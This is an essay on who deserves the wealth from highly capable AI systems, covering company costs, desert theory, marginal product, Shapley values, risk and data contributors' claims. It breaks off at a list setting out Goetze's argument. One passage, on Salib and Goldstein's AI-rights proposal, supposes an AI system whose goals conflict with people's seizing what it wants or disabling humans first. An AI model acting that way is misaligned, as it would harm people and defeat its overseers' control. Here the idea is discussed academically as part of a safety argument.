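# Who Deserves the Wealth Produced by Highly Capable AI Systems

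## How AI systems earn money, and what it means to deserve it

Highly capable AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are computer programs that write text and software, answer questions and carry out long tasks for users. Selling them has made a few companies extremely valuable. Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, raised a record $81.3 billion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Who deserves this wealth is a question in distributive justice, the branch of political philosophy about who should have what. People dispute the answer partly because the companies built these systems using other people's text and images and other researchers' published methods, and ran them on other firms' machines. People also misunderstand each other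 because "the wealth" can mean several sums of money and "deserve" can mean several kinds of claim.

### How a company makes a system, and whom it pays

A system like Claude runs on a neural network, a very large set of numbers called parameters that turn input text into output text. Making a frontier system, one of the most capable, means finding good values for those numbers.

Building an AI system starts with collecting data. Crawlers, programs that copy web pages automatically, gather text, images, video and music from across the internet, and engineers then remove duplicates, spam and broken pages. The people who wrote the text did most of the work at this stage, and most of them get nothing from the AI companies. There are exceptions, such as the software company Adobe, which offered to buy short videos of people doing everyday things like opening a door (Furendal 2024, *Collective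 ownership of AI*). Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers have answered each other's questions since 2008, sold AI developers access to its archive. When the programmers complained, the company pointed to a clause in its terms of service that made their answers its property. The contributors' claim depends on how much each of them added to the finished system, which is hard to determine.

Research comes next. Salaried researchers work out how to arrange the network, how to adjust its parameters and which data to feed it, and they build on methods they did not have to pay for. Before the mid-2010s, most notable AI models came out of universities, and in 2017 Google released the first transformer, the design behind today's language models. Furendal points out that nobody can own machine learning as such. The costly part of research is the experiments. Epoch AI, a research institute that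 tracks the industry, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on research compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used for research. Only about $500 million of this went on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest went on smaller trial runs, machine-made training data and basic research, much of which never reached a customer directly.

The final run begins with pre-training. The network processes an enormous amount of text, predicting each next fragment of a word, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make the right prediction more likely. This takes a great many chips and few people. Furendal cites an estimate of about $900 for training the original transformer and about $190 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows the cost of the most expensive run to date rising from under $1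 million a decade ago to hundreds of millions now. The money goes to cloud companies, through them to chip makers, and also to memory makers. Memory accounts for nearly two-thirds of the component cost of an AI chip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

After pre-training, a network is good at continuing a text but unreliable at answering questions. So companies hire people, often through contractors, to write example answers and to pick the better of two outputs. Further training then shifts the network towards what these labellers preferred.

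Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the system attempts tasks whose results a program can check, such as writing code that must pass a test, and training strengthens whatever steps led to success. People design the tasks and the checks, and computers run huge numbers of attempts, so the cost is again mostly compute.

The company then sells the result. Anthropic charges developers by the token, which is a fragment of a word. Sonnet 5.5, one of its cheaper models, costs $2 per million tokens it reads and $10 per million it writes. Anthropic also sells subscriptions from $20 a month. Usage charges brought in $26.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of revenue, and subscriptions brought in the remaining $6.9 billion, according to share-sale filing figures in Sacra's investor-research profile, *Anthropic*. About 11,900 large customers supplied roughly three-quarters of revenue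 over the previous year, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Each answer uses compute, so a popular model keeps costing the company money after its training ends.

Epoch AI compiled the spending of three companies for which it could find figures: Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The amounts are in millions of US dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
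|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total costs | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with "other") | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |

Compute took about 70% of Anthropic's costs, 57% of MiniMax's and 62% of Z.ai's. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese firms, come from the documents they published when they went public. Anthropic's figure is approximate because it rests on press reports of the company's own projections. By contrast, Furendal cites an estimate for Gemini Ultra that adds salaries to the training bill and totals $630 million, and he calculates that pay makes up more than two-thirds of it. But that estimate covers one model in 2023, and company-wide accounts are a better guide to where the money goes.

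The table doesn't list data or labelling separately, but its "other" row gives a rough upper limit on what the firms spent on them. That row covers everything except compute and staff, and came to $86 million at MiniMax (27% of its costs) and $48 million at Z.ai (15%). Those sums also include marketing and offices, so unless the firms employ their labellers directly, they must have paid less than that for labelling and data licences, perhaps much less.

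In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion and spent $18.8 billion on compute and infrastructure, or about 55% of its operating costs. Its compute bill was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, against $433 million for the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases of about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, including about $121 billion for Google's cloud, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Google is also an investor in Anthropic, so it gains both as supplier and as part-owner. OpenAI's costs follow a similar pattern. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relies on leaked accounts for 2025, estimates that close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft.

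### The share of the work that AI does

The workers discussed so far have been human, but AI systems are doing more and more of the work. By September 2026 Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code, according to a company filing described in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026). The 15 people who design custom chips for the company also use Claude for engineering and design work, according to a November press report that Sacra cites.

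Anthropic expects more of this. In its amended filing, which Rijo quotes, it warns investors that it may "imminently" reach a threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

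An AI system that writes 90% of the code does not do 90% of the labour, because deciding what to build and catching mistakes are also labour. But when engineers mostly direct and review, their claim to the product starts to look like a manager's. The machine they direct also learned to program from code other people wrote. The closer AI systems come to building their successors without people, the more the argument about labour becomes one about who owns the machine and whose past work went into it.

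### Revenue, profit, valuation and the gain to users

Newspaper figures for how much money there is in AI can differ a hundredfold, because they measure different things.

Revenue is what customers pay. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company spent about 58 cents of each dollar on compute.

Profit depends heavily on what counts as a cost. Anthropic made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026 but an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.62 billion, as Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. The adjusted figure leaves out non-cash charges, mainly shares given to employees and contributions to charity. This matters for the question of who gets the wealth, because shares given to employees are AI wealth already going to some of the people who built the systems.

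The net loss for the same half-year, about $80 billion, needs the most careful interpretation because nearly all of it is bookkeeping. Anthropic had raised money through notes that convert into shares. As investors valued the company more highly, the shares it owed the noteholders became worth more, and accounting rules require that increase to be recorded as a loss. Over nine months, the company's operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used.

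Valuation is what investors think a whole company is worth, based on what they expect it to earn over many years. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports that the share price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May. The shares closed just over $97 on the first day of trading, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). That rise added roughly $250 billion to the company's value, more than seven times its revenue for the previous nine months, and it did not come from selling more tokens. Valuation can fall just as fast, but it is still real wealth to shareholders, who can sell their shares or borrow against them today.

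Control of a company can also be separate from a claim to its wealth. Under Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company set up by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the general votes and no right to any money. Most of the board answers to a separate trust. A plan could therefore give the public a stake in AI wealth but no say over AI.

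Users gain the difference between what a service is worth to them and what they pay. Someone who pays $20 a month for Claude and would have paid $100 is $80 better off, though that $80 doesn't appear in any accounts. Competition moves money between this measure and the others. Anthropic estimated that its price cuts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. On work customers would have bought anyway, the cuts saved them money at the company's expense.

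"AI wealth" here means the profits from building and selling highly capable AI systems and the value of the companies that do so. It excludes revenue, most of which is other people's income, and the benefit to users, which they already have. Excluding the benefit to users slightly favours the companies' critics. Defenders of the companies can fairly reply that the public has already received a large share of the benefit through cheap and useful services, and anyone who proposes taking more should answer this point.

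### Desert, entitlement, need and agreement

To deserve something is to have a claim to it because of what one has done or is. For example, a student who writes an excellent essay deserves a high grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* calls the student the deserver, the grade the desert, and the quality of the essay the desert base, or desert basis, which is the fact about the student that makes the grade fitting.

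People rarely argue about the basis of desert for essays, but pay is harder. The encyclopedia describes an employee who works hard, produces a lot, is loyal, and needs money because of family health problems. Everyone may agree that this employee deserves a raise but disagree about why. AI wealth raises the same problem on a larger scale. People who build AI systems may point to their contribution, their effort or the risk they took, and these can favour different people. An investor who risked a fortune may have put in no effort, while a labeller may have worked very hard but added little that another labeller could not have.

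Philosophers have proposed limits on what can make someone deserving. One, which Joel Feinberg mentioned, is that it must be a fact about that person, so shareholders cannot deserve money just because the engineers do. Another is that people must be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. That would rule out rewards for pure luck, and it would cast doubt on whether anyone who bought Anthropic shares at $83 deserved the gain when they were worth $97 a day later. But this second limit has good counterexamples. Diners poisoned by a careless restaurant deserve compensation even though they weren't responsible for the poisoning. If copying people's work without asking wrongs them, contributors are in a similar position, and their claim does not depend on having worked hard.

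Feinberg also allowed that things other than persons can be deserving, as when we say that an ancient city deserves to survive. Someone might therefore ask whether an AI system that writes 90% of the code deserves anything for it. At present no one pays the system, and its owner receives whatever its work earns, so in practice the question is what the owner may keep.

Entitlement depends on how someone acquired a thing, not on whether they deserve it. A customer whose new kettle breaks under guarantee is entitled to a refund, whether or not they are pleasant. In the encyclopedia's clearer example, a rich man leaves everything to a vicious and already wealthy grandchild and nothing to the poor one who was always kind to him. The vicious grandchild is legally entitled to the money, but most people would say the kind one deserved it more.

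The difference between entitlement and desert matters most where rules are missing or new. Entitlement in the ordinary sense requires a rule, such as a guarantee, a contract or a law of inheritance, but desert does not. If organisers cancel a competition, an athlete who trained for it for years still deserved a chance to compete, even if no rule guaranteed one. Stack Overflow's terms of service likewise settle what the company is entitled to, but not whether the programmers deserved a share. Current law therefore cannot settle the argument over AI wealth, because a legislature can change the law and the argument is about whether it should. Defenders of existing ownership can reply, with some philosophers in the tradition of John Locke, that a fair history of acquisition creates a moral title that a legislature ought to respect, regardless of current law.

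Claims based on need are simpler. A school gives a hungry child a free lunch because the child is hungry, whether or not the child did anything to earn it. A claim like this can be very strong without having anything to do with desert.

The fair agreement approach starts from the rules for dividing things. Suppose four people are about to rent a flat in which one room is much better than the others, and they settle how to divide the rent before they know who will get that room. Their agreement has some authority over them because none of them could bend it to their own advantage. On this approach, nobody deserves a particular share in advance, but people have a claim to whatever fair rules would give them.

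The concept of economic rent applies to all of these. Rent is income above what it takes to bring a resource or an effort into use. If a farmer would lease out a field for as little as $1,000 a year, and a new railway station next door raises the price to $10,000, then $9,000 of that is rent, because the farmer would have leased out the field without it. Wages can include rent too. An engineer who would have taken a job for $400,000 and gets $4 million after a bidding war is collecting mostly rent, and Furendal speculates that rent-seeking by scarce top engineers is one reason training costs so much. Taking rent away does not, in principle, stop the work from happening, so someone who denies that AI profits are deserved will want to show that they are rent. How much of them is rent is an empirical question, and the answer is disputed.

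Five views about who has a claim to AI wealth have serious defenders. Some people argue that it should go to the founders, staff and investors, whose contribution, effort and risk created the systems. Others favour the people whose writing, images, code and recorded behaviour went into the training data. Defenders of legitimate title say the wealth belongs to whoever acquired it fairly, whether or not they deserve it, as long as they left others no worse off. On the common-inheritance view, everyone has a share because AI draws mainly on knowledge and culture that belong to no one in particular. Defenders of the fifth view set aside past contributions and argue that the wealth should be divided by the rules people would accept if they had to choose them on fair terms.

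## The claim of those who build and finance AI: contribution, effort and risk

Founders, staff and investors have the most familiar claim to AI wealth, because without them there would be no ChatGPT or Claude to sell. The usual defence of their claim appeals to contribution. The philosopher Serena Olsaretti finds three premises in it: that productive contribution is a plausible basis for deserving income, that distribution according to contribution is just, and that free-market incomes reflect what people contributed. Testing the last premise requires a measure of contribution, and the one economists normally use works badly for AI.

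### The case for the builders and their backers

Economists measure contribution by marginal product, the output that would be lost if an employer used one less unit of an input. Suppose nine bakers make 900 loaves a day and ten make 980. A baker's marginal product is then 80 loaves. If the owner pays a baker less than the value of 80 loaves, a rival bakery can gain by offering the baker a little more. If the owner pays more than that, he loses money on the tenth baker. Competition therefore pushes the wage towards the value of 80 loaves, and the same reasoning applies to the rent on an oven.

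In *The Distribution of Wealth* (1899), the American economist John Bates Clark turned this into a moral claim. He argued that incomes obey a natural law which, without friction, would give every "agent of production", such as labour or capital, the wealth it creates. Fiorito and Vatiero recount that Clark thought society's right to continue in its present form depended on this.

N. Gregory Mankiw (2010), in *Spreading the Wealth Around*, revived the idea as the "Just Deserts Theory", which holds that people who contribute more to society deserve a higher income, even if they need no incentive to work. Part of Mankiw's evidence is that few people object to the millions J. K. Rowling earned from Harry Potter, but many object when bankers collect bonuses after public money has kept their bank alive. Mankiw adds that in a competitive market everyone's income equals the value of their marginal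 product, so under ideal conditions everyone gets what they deserve.

Mankiw also argues that anyone who accepts people's freedom to leave an economy must accept market incomes. If people who trade with each other may leave, alone or in groups, whenever they could do better on their own, a division of the goods survives only if no person or group would gain by leaving. Economists call the surviving divisions the core, and Gerard Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved in 1963 that the core shrinks to the competitive market outcomes as the number of traders grows.

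AI founders fit this theory better than most rich people. Mankiw (2013), in *Defending the One Percent*, imagined a perfectly equal society in which an entrepreneur like Steve Jobs introduces a new product and becomes much richer than everyone else. The economist Robert Solow, in *Greg Mankiw and the One Percent*, complained that Mankiw wrote as if the richest one per cent were mainly innovators of this kind. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic are such innovators, and tens of millions of customers choose to pay for their products. Defenders can also cite the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators generally keep only a small part of the value they create.

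The political philosopher David Miller defends a more modest version. In *Our unfinished debate about market socialism* (2014), he recalls arguing that desert based on productive contribution might justify a market economy. That economy could be socialist, in which case people would still compete for pay but private investors need not own the firms. In *Sidgwick and Rawls on Distributive Justice and Desert*, Miller adds that desert should guide the choice of institutions without fixing each person's pay. Good institutions would, for instance, remove discrimination in hiring and forms of property that let monopolies collect undeserved rents. On this account, an engineer at an AI company may well deserve a high salary, but whether the shareholders deserve anything is a separate question.

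Stephen Kershnar (2005), in *Giving Capitalists Their Due*, argues the shareholders' side, taking a capitalist to be someone who controls production and owns the assets. Profit beyond the normal return on capital appears when someone moves resources from a worse use to a better one. Costs fall and buyers get the same goods for less, so the size of the profit roughly tracks the gain to everyone else, until rivals copy the change and the extra profit fades. An investor who backed language models while most money was going elsewhere fits this description well, but someone who bought Anthropic shares from another investor on the first day of trading does not, because that buyer organised nothing and the company received none of the money.

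Effort gives the builders less support. The philosopher G. A. Cohen, who opposed Miller in the debate over market socialism, held that only effort can make someone deserve more pay. A founder who works 80 hours a week may put in twice the effort of a labeller who works 40, but the founder's fortune can be many thousands of times larger. Miller replies that effort deserves reward only when people direct it intelligently at something useful, and that contributing usually takes effort. Effort and achievement can also both deserve reward, as when a school gives one prize for the best work and another for trying hardest. That is a fair reply to Cohen, but it leaves contribution to justify nearly all of the gap in wealth between founder and labeller.

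### Why the payments can exceed the output

Suppose the builders accept Clark's rule that every input should be paid its marginal product. The payments must come out of the output, so it matters whether they add up to exactly that output. A theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Leonhard Euler can be used to determine whether they do.

Let output Q depend on K units of compute and L units of staff time, so that Q = F(K, L). Output scales with degree r if multiplying both inputs by any number t multiplies output by t to the power r:

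F(tK, tL) = t^r × F(K, L)

With r = 1, which economists call constant returns to scale, doubling the inputs doubles the output. With r = 1.5, doubling the inputs multiplies output by about 2.8. Now let t rise slightly above 1 and compare how fast the two sides grow, which means differentiating both with respect to t and setting t = 1. On the left, every unit of compute and every hour of staff time adds its marginal product, MPK or MPL. The right side grows at r times Q. So:

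K × MPK + L × MPL = r × Q

The left side is the total paid if every unit of input receives its marginal product. With r = 1, this total equals output exactly, as Clark's theory requires. With r = 1.5, it is 150% of output. For example, let Q = K^0.75 × L^0.75, with 16 units of each input. Output is 64 and each unit's marginal product is 3, so paying all 32 units would take 96.

AI companies face increasing returns because training a system costs far more than running another copy of it. Suppose training costs $10 billion, and each $1 billion spent on running the system provides one unit of service. Spending $20 billion in total provides 10 units, while spending $40 billion provides 30, since the company doesn't have to train the system again. At $20 billion, an extra $1 billion adds one unit. If each $1 billion entitled its contributor to one unit, the claims would total 20 units, but only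 10 exist. At that level of spending, r is 2.

Anthropic spent more on research and training in 2025 than on serving users, so a large part of its costs does not grow with each answer. But it keeps training new systems and spends more on training as it grows, so over several years training behaves less like a fixed cost. Nobody has a reliable estimate of r for the industry, but for a system that already exists, it is hard to see how r could be as low as 1.

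Text, research methods and trained parameters cause a further difficulty because they are non-rival, meaning that one person can use them without leaving less for others. A company that doubles the chips and staff that serve its answers can serve twice as many with the same parameters. Paying chip owners and staff their marginal products would therefore use up the whole output and leave nothing for the research that produced the system or the writers whose text trained it.

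Competition cannot solve this problem, though defenders might argue that it will, as it does for bakers. A company that sold each unit in the example at the $1 billion it costs to run would take in $10 billion against costs of $20 billion. To survive, it must charge more than an extra answer costs, and perfect competition rules that out. Clark was describing an economy in which methods, tastes and the quantities of labour and capital had stopped changing, and he compared actual prices to waves around the level they would settle at in that economy. The AI industry is very far from that state. Kershnar concedes that the entrepreneur's extra profit would vanish in an ideal market, so the ideal market cannot justify that profit.

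The natural fix, shrinking everyone's payment in proportion until the payments add up to what was produced, can let a tiny individual difference decide who gets wealth that people mostly produced together. The philosopher Evan Behrle gives an example in *Desert and Economic Interdependence*. One hundred workers produce something together. Ninety-nine of them each make a difference of 0.001% to the total, and the last makes a difference of 0.1%. The differences add up to less than 0.2%, yet dividing the whole product in proportion to them would give the last worker about half of it.

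### Dividing 90 units between data, compute and staff

A small example shows what a better method of division would have to handle. Data, compute and staff together produce 90 units of wealth. Compute and staff can produce 60 without the contributors' data by using free substitute text. Every other combination produces nothing.

Removing the data reduces output by 30, and removing either compute or staff reduces it by 90. These marginal products add up to 210, so paying each input its marginal product, as Clark's rule requires, would take more than twice the total output.

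The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, avoids this. To calculate it, we suppose that the parties join one at a time, credit each with the increase in output when it joins, and average those credits over every possible order. Three parties can join in six orders. The data adds something only in the two orders where it comes last, and then it adds 30, so its average is 60 divided by 6, or 10. Compute adds 90 in the two orders where it comes last and 60 in the one where it joins after staff but before the data. That totals 240, for an average of 40. Staff are in the same position as compute and also get 40. The shares add up to the full output of 90.

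Everything now depends on what the free substitute text can do.

| Yield of compute and staff with substitute text | Marginal products of data, compute, staff | Shapley values of data, compute, staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitute) | 90, 90, 90 | 30, 30, 30 |
| 60 | 30, 90, 90 | 10, 40, 40 |
| 90 (perfect substitute) | 0, 90, 90 | 0, 45, 45 |

The contributors did the same work in all three rows, but their share ranges from a third to nothing depending on a fact about other people's text. Whoever calculates the shares also has to decide what "without the data" means. It could mean without one novelist's books, without everything under copyright, or without anything written outside the companies, and each choice gives a different answer.

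How we count the parties matters just as much. If we split the staff into researchers and engineers, both indispensable, and change nothing else, the data comes last in only a quarter of the orders, so its share drops from 10 to 7.5. The other three parties get 27.5 each, which raises the staff's combined share from 40 to 55 even though they do no more than before.

Mankiw's freedom to leave helps even less here. The compute suppliers and staff can leave and produce 60 without the data, so the data suppliers can get at most 30, and any share from 0 to 30 is stable. How the compute suppliers and staff split the rest is undetermined, since neither can produce anything without the other. The Debreu and Scarf result requires many traders, but in the market for the most capable AI, a handful of companies buy from a handful of chip makers and cloud firms.

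Shapley's method is a sensible way to settle a bargain between parties who agree on the figures, but it does not measure desert. It divides the whole output and gives equal shares to parties who add the same amount. Behrle uses an example from Thomas Mulligan, a philosopher who defends meritocracy. A capitalist owns tools, the first worker to use them produces $10 of goods, and a second produces $7 more. The Shapley values are $9 for the capitalist and $4 for each worker. The capitalist would get the same $9 whether he had made, inherited or stolen the tools, because the shares depend only on what each combination of parties can produce. An argument that he deserves the $9 also needs the premise that he did something to deserve credit for the tools. An argument that investors in AI deserve their share needs a similar premise, since other people designed and made the chips their money pays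 for.

Behrle's deeper objection is that the method requires asking what each person would add to the economy in every possible order of joining it, including first, when their job might not exist. There would be no work for a specialist in reinforcement learning in an economy with no chips, no internet and no other programmers. Behrle makes this point about an investment bank analyst, and it seems at least as true of an AI engineer.

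### Talent, merit and joint work

Even if someone found a satisfactory measure of contribution, the political philosopher John Rawls would deny that it settles what people deserve. He argued that nobody deserves to be born clever, and that even the character that lets a person work hard depends largely on a fortunate family and upbringing. On this view, a brilliant engineer can take no credit for the talent and character behind their contribution.

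Miller's reply is convincing within its limits. Rawls assumes that a person can deserve something on a certain basis only if they also deserve everything that went into that basis. We do not ordinarily assume this. A violinist did not earn her musical ear, but she practised for twenty years and played the concert, and she deserves the applause. Miller does require that the person intended the result and brought it about through their own powers rather than by a freak accident, a condition most AI engineers meet.

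The economists Friedrich Hayek and Frank Knight generally preferred markets to state planning, but both thought it a mistake to defend markets on the ground that they reward merit. Knight pointed out that incomes depend heavily on inheritance and luck. Hayek argued that buyers pay for what a service is worth to them, and neither know nor care how much merit there was in providing it. The philosopher Joseph Heath has recently made a similar argument. The editorial *On the Very Idea of a Just Wage* summarises his view as being that markets exist to steer labour and capital to their most efficient uses, not to reward talent.

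A defender of contribution can accept most of this. Mankiw and Miller want people to be paid for the value they provide to others, so it does not trouble them that buyers ignore merit. But price is also a poor guide to that value. Behrle notes that people with more money can bid more for the same benefit. Large customers supply most of Anthropic's revenue, while a pupil who benefits greatly from a free chatbot adds nothing to it. Hayek defends markets on the grounds of freedom and the use of dispersed knowledge. AI companies could adopt his argument, but only if they stopped claiming to deserve the money.

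Amartya Sen objected that when many inputs work together, the marginal calculation does not show who produced what. If a furniture workshop would make one chair fewer without a certain carpenter, it does not follow that the carpenter made any particular chair. Behrle agrees but thinks Sen's objection proves less than it seems to, because the missing chair can still measure how important the carpenter was as a cause of the output.

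Behrle's own objection builds on Feinberg's point that a desert basis must be a fact about the deserving person. In Behrle's example, one hundred workers build a magic house that multiplies whatever is put inside by a hundred. Each worker brings a little of the material, and the house would have stood without any one worker's share. Then 99 of them each put in one bushel of wheat and the last puts in ten. If desert followed marginal product, the last worker would deserve 1,000 bushels and the others 100 each. But everyone built the house, and the house accounts for 990 of the last worker's 1,000 bushels. Behrle concludes that the right ratio must be less unequal than ten to one.

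An AI company resembles the house. A researcher who finds a way to halve the cost of a training run adds a great deal, but only because chip makers, power stations, labellers and a vast stock of text already exist. If any of these were missing, the researcher's marginal product would fall to zero.

One could object that other people also depend on the researcher, who therefore deserves some credit for what they produce. Behrle answers that each worker usually makes only a small difference to what the others can produce, because adding people to the same equipment brings diminishing returns. This argument is weaker for AI than for bakeries, because a training method is non-rival, so one researcher's idea can raise the productivity of every data centre at once. Behrle then falls back on the point that even an extraordinary entrepreneur's effect depends on many other groups, each of them indispensable.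 That is true, and it supports giving those groups a large share, but it does not show that everyone should get the same.

Matt Bruenig (2013) makes a different objection to the theory in *A circularity in Just Deserts*. Suppose one worker has a marginal product of 80 and is paid 80, and another has a marginal product of 40 and is paid 40. The theory's supporters will call the institutions just. If the rules changed so that colleges could not select their students, some people who would have become accountants would become architects, and everybody's marginal product would shift. Pay would shift to match, so the new institutions would be just by the same standard. Copyright law can change incomes in the same way. If AI companies had to buy a licence for every text, the owners of the data would earn more, and staff and investors less. Incomes could match marginal products under either law,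 so the match gives no reason to prefer one law to the other.

### Risk, and luck in the race

Early investors also argue that they deserve their returns because they could have lost everything. In *Capitalism does not reward risk* (2014), Bruenig imagines two people who make equally risky investments. One gets a large return and the other loses the money. If people deserved returns for bearing risk, both investors would deserve the same return, but they don't get it. *Wages of Abstinence and Risk* (Bruenig, 2015) compares the successful investor to a lottery winner.

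The best argument for rewarding risk-takers is that they deserve a fair gamble, whatever the outcome. Someone who puts $1 million into a company with a one-in-ten chance of success must collect $10 million if it succeeds to break even on average. If the state takes winnings afterwards and does nothing for the losers, it turns a fair bet into a bad one that few people would have made.

This reply justifies a large return, but only up to a limit. An investor who wants an average gain of 20% on that bet needs $12 million if the company succeeds. If the stake turns out to be worth $500 million, the risk justifies $12 million of it, and the remaining $488 million needs some other justification. How much of the gain on AI shares exceeds that limit depends on the odds investors thought they faced when they bought, which are hard to reconstruct now that everyone knows which companies succeeded.

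Luck also matters when several companies race to build the same thing. Suppose a company launches a system six months before a rival would have launched one just as good, and keeps its customers for five years. It earns five years of profits for giving users the system six months sooner. Economists' definition of a worker's marginal product doesn't account for this, because it assumes that nobody replaces the missing worker, whereas in a close race somebody would.

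A runner who wins by a hundredth of a second still deserves the gold medal, and Miller's conditions allow for that, since the runner meant to win and won by running. But deserving the medal does not determine how large the prize should be. Kershnar would reply that rivals soon copy a successful product and the leader's extra profit shrinks. Anthropic's price cuts in 2026 are some evidence for this. If the lead is short, luck matters less and there is a smaller fortune to justify. The objection is strongest where a narrow win gives a company a lasting lead.

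### Whether AI systems could deserve a share

Clark counted capital among the "agents of production," and its owner collects whatever it earns. That seemed harmless when capital meant looms and railways, but Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. If a human programmer would deserve pay for writing that code, anyone who thinks contribution earns a reward has to explain why Claude deserves nothing.

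Contributing to a result does not seem to be enough to deserve a reward for it. An ox that ploughs a field contributes to the harvest, but nobody thinks the farmer owes it a wage. Kershnar holds that agents deserve things only for acts they are morally responsible for, and Miller requires an intention. AI systems plan their work, notice mistakes and change course, which looks like intention from outside, but philosophers disagree about whether intention requires anything more.

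Builders cannot dismiss the AI system's claim to the wealth by saying that its abilities came from its training and it did nothing to earn them. Rawls makes the same argument about human talent, and anyone who uses Miller's reply to defend a gifted engineer has already agreed that undeserved abilities can be the source of deserved rewards. The fact that the company made the system is not enough to dismiss its claim either, because parents and teachers make a programmer possible and have no right to the programmer's salary.

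A stronger reason to refuse is that deserving a reward requires having interests. Kershnar holds that when someone deserves a reward for a good act, the reward must be good for them. Feinberg gives the example of an ancient city that deserves to be preserved. Paying the city a salary would make no sense, because money cannot make things go better for a city. An AI system can deserve wages only if having them could be good for it. If welfare consists of pleasure, the system must have feelings. Kershnar also counts fulfilled desires and goods such as knowledge and agency, and on those views a system without feelings might conceivably qualify. Nobody knows how to test for any of this with confidence, so today's systems have no established claim and the question remains open.

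In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose that the law let advanced AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, as companies already can. Their reason is safety rather than desert. If an AI system's goals conflict with ours and it has no legal way to pursue them, each side has a motive to disable the other first. A system that can earn and keep money stands to lose from a fight and gain from further trade.

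One objection is that trade prevents conflict only while each side needs the other. An AI system that could take what it wanted would have little reason to sell its labour. A company could also train its system to want to hand back its wages, which would then in effect be company income.

A more basic problem is that a company can run one system as a thousand copies, and it is unclear whether the wage belongs to each copy, to the underlying parameters or to the whole group. The choice affects the size of the shares as well as the bookkeeping. In the 90-unit example, splitting the staff in two raised their total from 40 to 55, and an AI workforce that counted every copy as a party could claim almost everything. If the copies kept what they earned, AI wealth would also move further away from the human contributors, users and displaced workers who now say they have too little of it.

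## The claim of the people whose work trained the models

AI companies get their training data from three groups of people, and each group has a different claim. Authors, artists and programmers made identifiable works, such as novels and paintings. Internet users left records of what they did, such as searches, clicks and tagged photos, usually while trying to do something else. Labellers earned wages for writing and ranking answers to train AI systems.

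The labellers' complaint is about how much they earned. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind ChatGPT), Kandpal and Raffel (2025) cite 2023 press estimates that run from about $1 to $50 an hour across all kinds of labelling. Some of this gap reflects skill, since a doctor who checks medical answers can ask for more than someone who draws boxes around cars in photos. Some of it probably reflects where labellers live and what other jobs they could get. Such differences would weaken the argument that people deserve AI fortunes because of what they contributed, since a good example answer improves a system by the same amount whether its writer lives in Nairobi or New York. Still, labellers agreed to a job and a price, while most people in the other two groups agreed to neither and got no money from the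 AI companies.

### Treating data as labour

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018), co-written by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the economist Glen Weyl, proposes that companies pay users for data as they pay workers. People produce something companies need whenever they tag a friend in a photo or review a barber. Companies treat this data as capital they found lying around, and offer free services in return. The paper argues that this arrangement gives users no reason to supply better data and leaves most of the gains with the companies. It also argues that the arrangement makes people more afraid of automation than they need to be, because nobody sees how much human work the machines still depend on.

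A market for data may not fix this. Lanier and Weyl argue in *Should we treat data as labor?* that a few dominant buyers hold the price down. Suppose each person's data is worth $2.50 a month to a company. A hundred people would supply it for $1, and fifty more would do so for $2. If the company has no rivals and must offer everyone the same price, it earns $150 by paying $1 to a hundred people and only $75 by paying $2 to all 150, so it pays $1 and does without the other fifty. Competing companies would bid the price up towards $2.50 and get more data.

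Jonker (2024), in *Is Data Labor?*, says that clicking on things online mostly doesn't fit the everyday idea of work. We think of work as effort, as something important in a life, and as the opposite of leisure, and scrolling through a friend's holiday photos is leisure. But Jonker thinks labour law is meant to address the weak position from which workers usually bargain, and users are usually in a weak position too. Leaving a social network means losing touch with the people on it, and leaving an email provider gets harder every year. Jonker concludes that laws modelled on labour law, which would help users form data unions and go on data strikes, are worth exploring.

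This is a good reason to give users more bargaining power, but it doesn't show that they deserve AI wealth. Users who put in no effort cannot claim a share on the basis of effort, and free email and maps already compensate them, though they might have held out for more. Authors and artists have a stronger case because making their works clearly took effort.

### Goetze's argument that image generators steal labour

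Artists who campaign against image generators often call them theft. Goetze (2024), in *AI Art is Theft*, tries to work out what kind of theft they could mean. Nobody has taken a painting off a wall, so it isn't a heist. Image generators sometimes reproduce a training image almost exactly, which would allow plagiarism, but this is uncommon. Goetze settles on theft of labour and builds the argument on John Locke's theory of property:

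1. People own themselves, so they own their labour.
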